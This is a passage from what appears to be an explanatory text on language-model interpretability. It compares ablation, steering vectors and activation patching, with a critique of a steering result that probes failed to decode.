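This moves each activation by only 0.6 and removes the same difference. So the offset that is harmless to a well-fitted probe can still distort an ablation.

Ablation also needs a control. Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions to check that the effect came from removing the property and not from general damage. If removing the probe's direction has no effect, the model may not use that direction, other directions may contain the same information, or later blocks may restore it.

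Steering adds a vector instead of removing one. Ravulapalli and colleagues used it to test whether the information in their activations could correct the models' mistakes. When the probe and the model disagreed, they added a vector pointing from the average activation for the model's answer to the average for the probe's answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same size corrected few mistakes. Steering also made some correct answers wrong. With a fixed layer and strength, it worked poorly in four smaller models. Even steering towards the correct answer fixed only 13% to 38% of those models' mistakes, so the limit was where they intervened, not the probe.

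Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, we could run a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", then copy the last token's activation at one layer from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activation contained enough information to change it. Patching the whole activation needs no probe, so it works whether or not the information is encoded linearly. It can therefore help distinguish information that a linear probe can't read from information that is absent at that point. A changed answer doesn't show exactly which property the activation contains, because it might contain the country and not yet the capital. A patch with no effect is also inconclusive, since the model may still get the original information from other tokens.

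Subhnil and colleagues note that a representation can affect behaviour even when the tested probes cannot decode it. They cite Nadaf, who averaged activations from prompts that contained worked examples of a task, subtracted the average from prompts without examples, and added the difference to new activations. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, this steered the model towards correct answers even though the logit lens, the tuned lens and a trained network all failed to decode those answers.

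This example is weaker than it first appears, partly because three of the five cases are the colour task, where the control made a positive result almost impossible. The lenses and the network were also applied to activations from before the steering, and they were used to look for the answer, whereas Nadaf argues that the added vector works as an instruction to perform the task. A probe trained to detect that instruction might well succeed, since steering adds the same vector, scaled by a chosen strength, to every activation. The general point still holds, because a probe can only find the property its labels describe, and the model may be using a different one.
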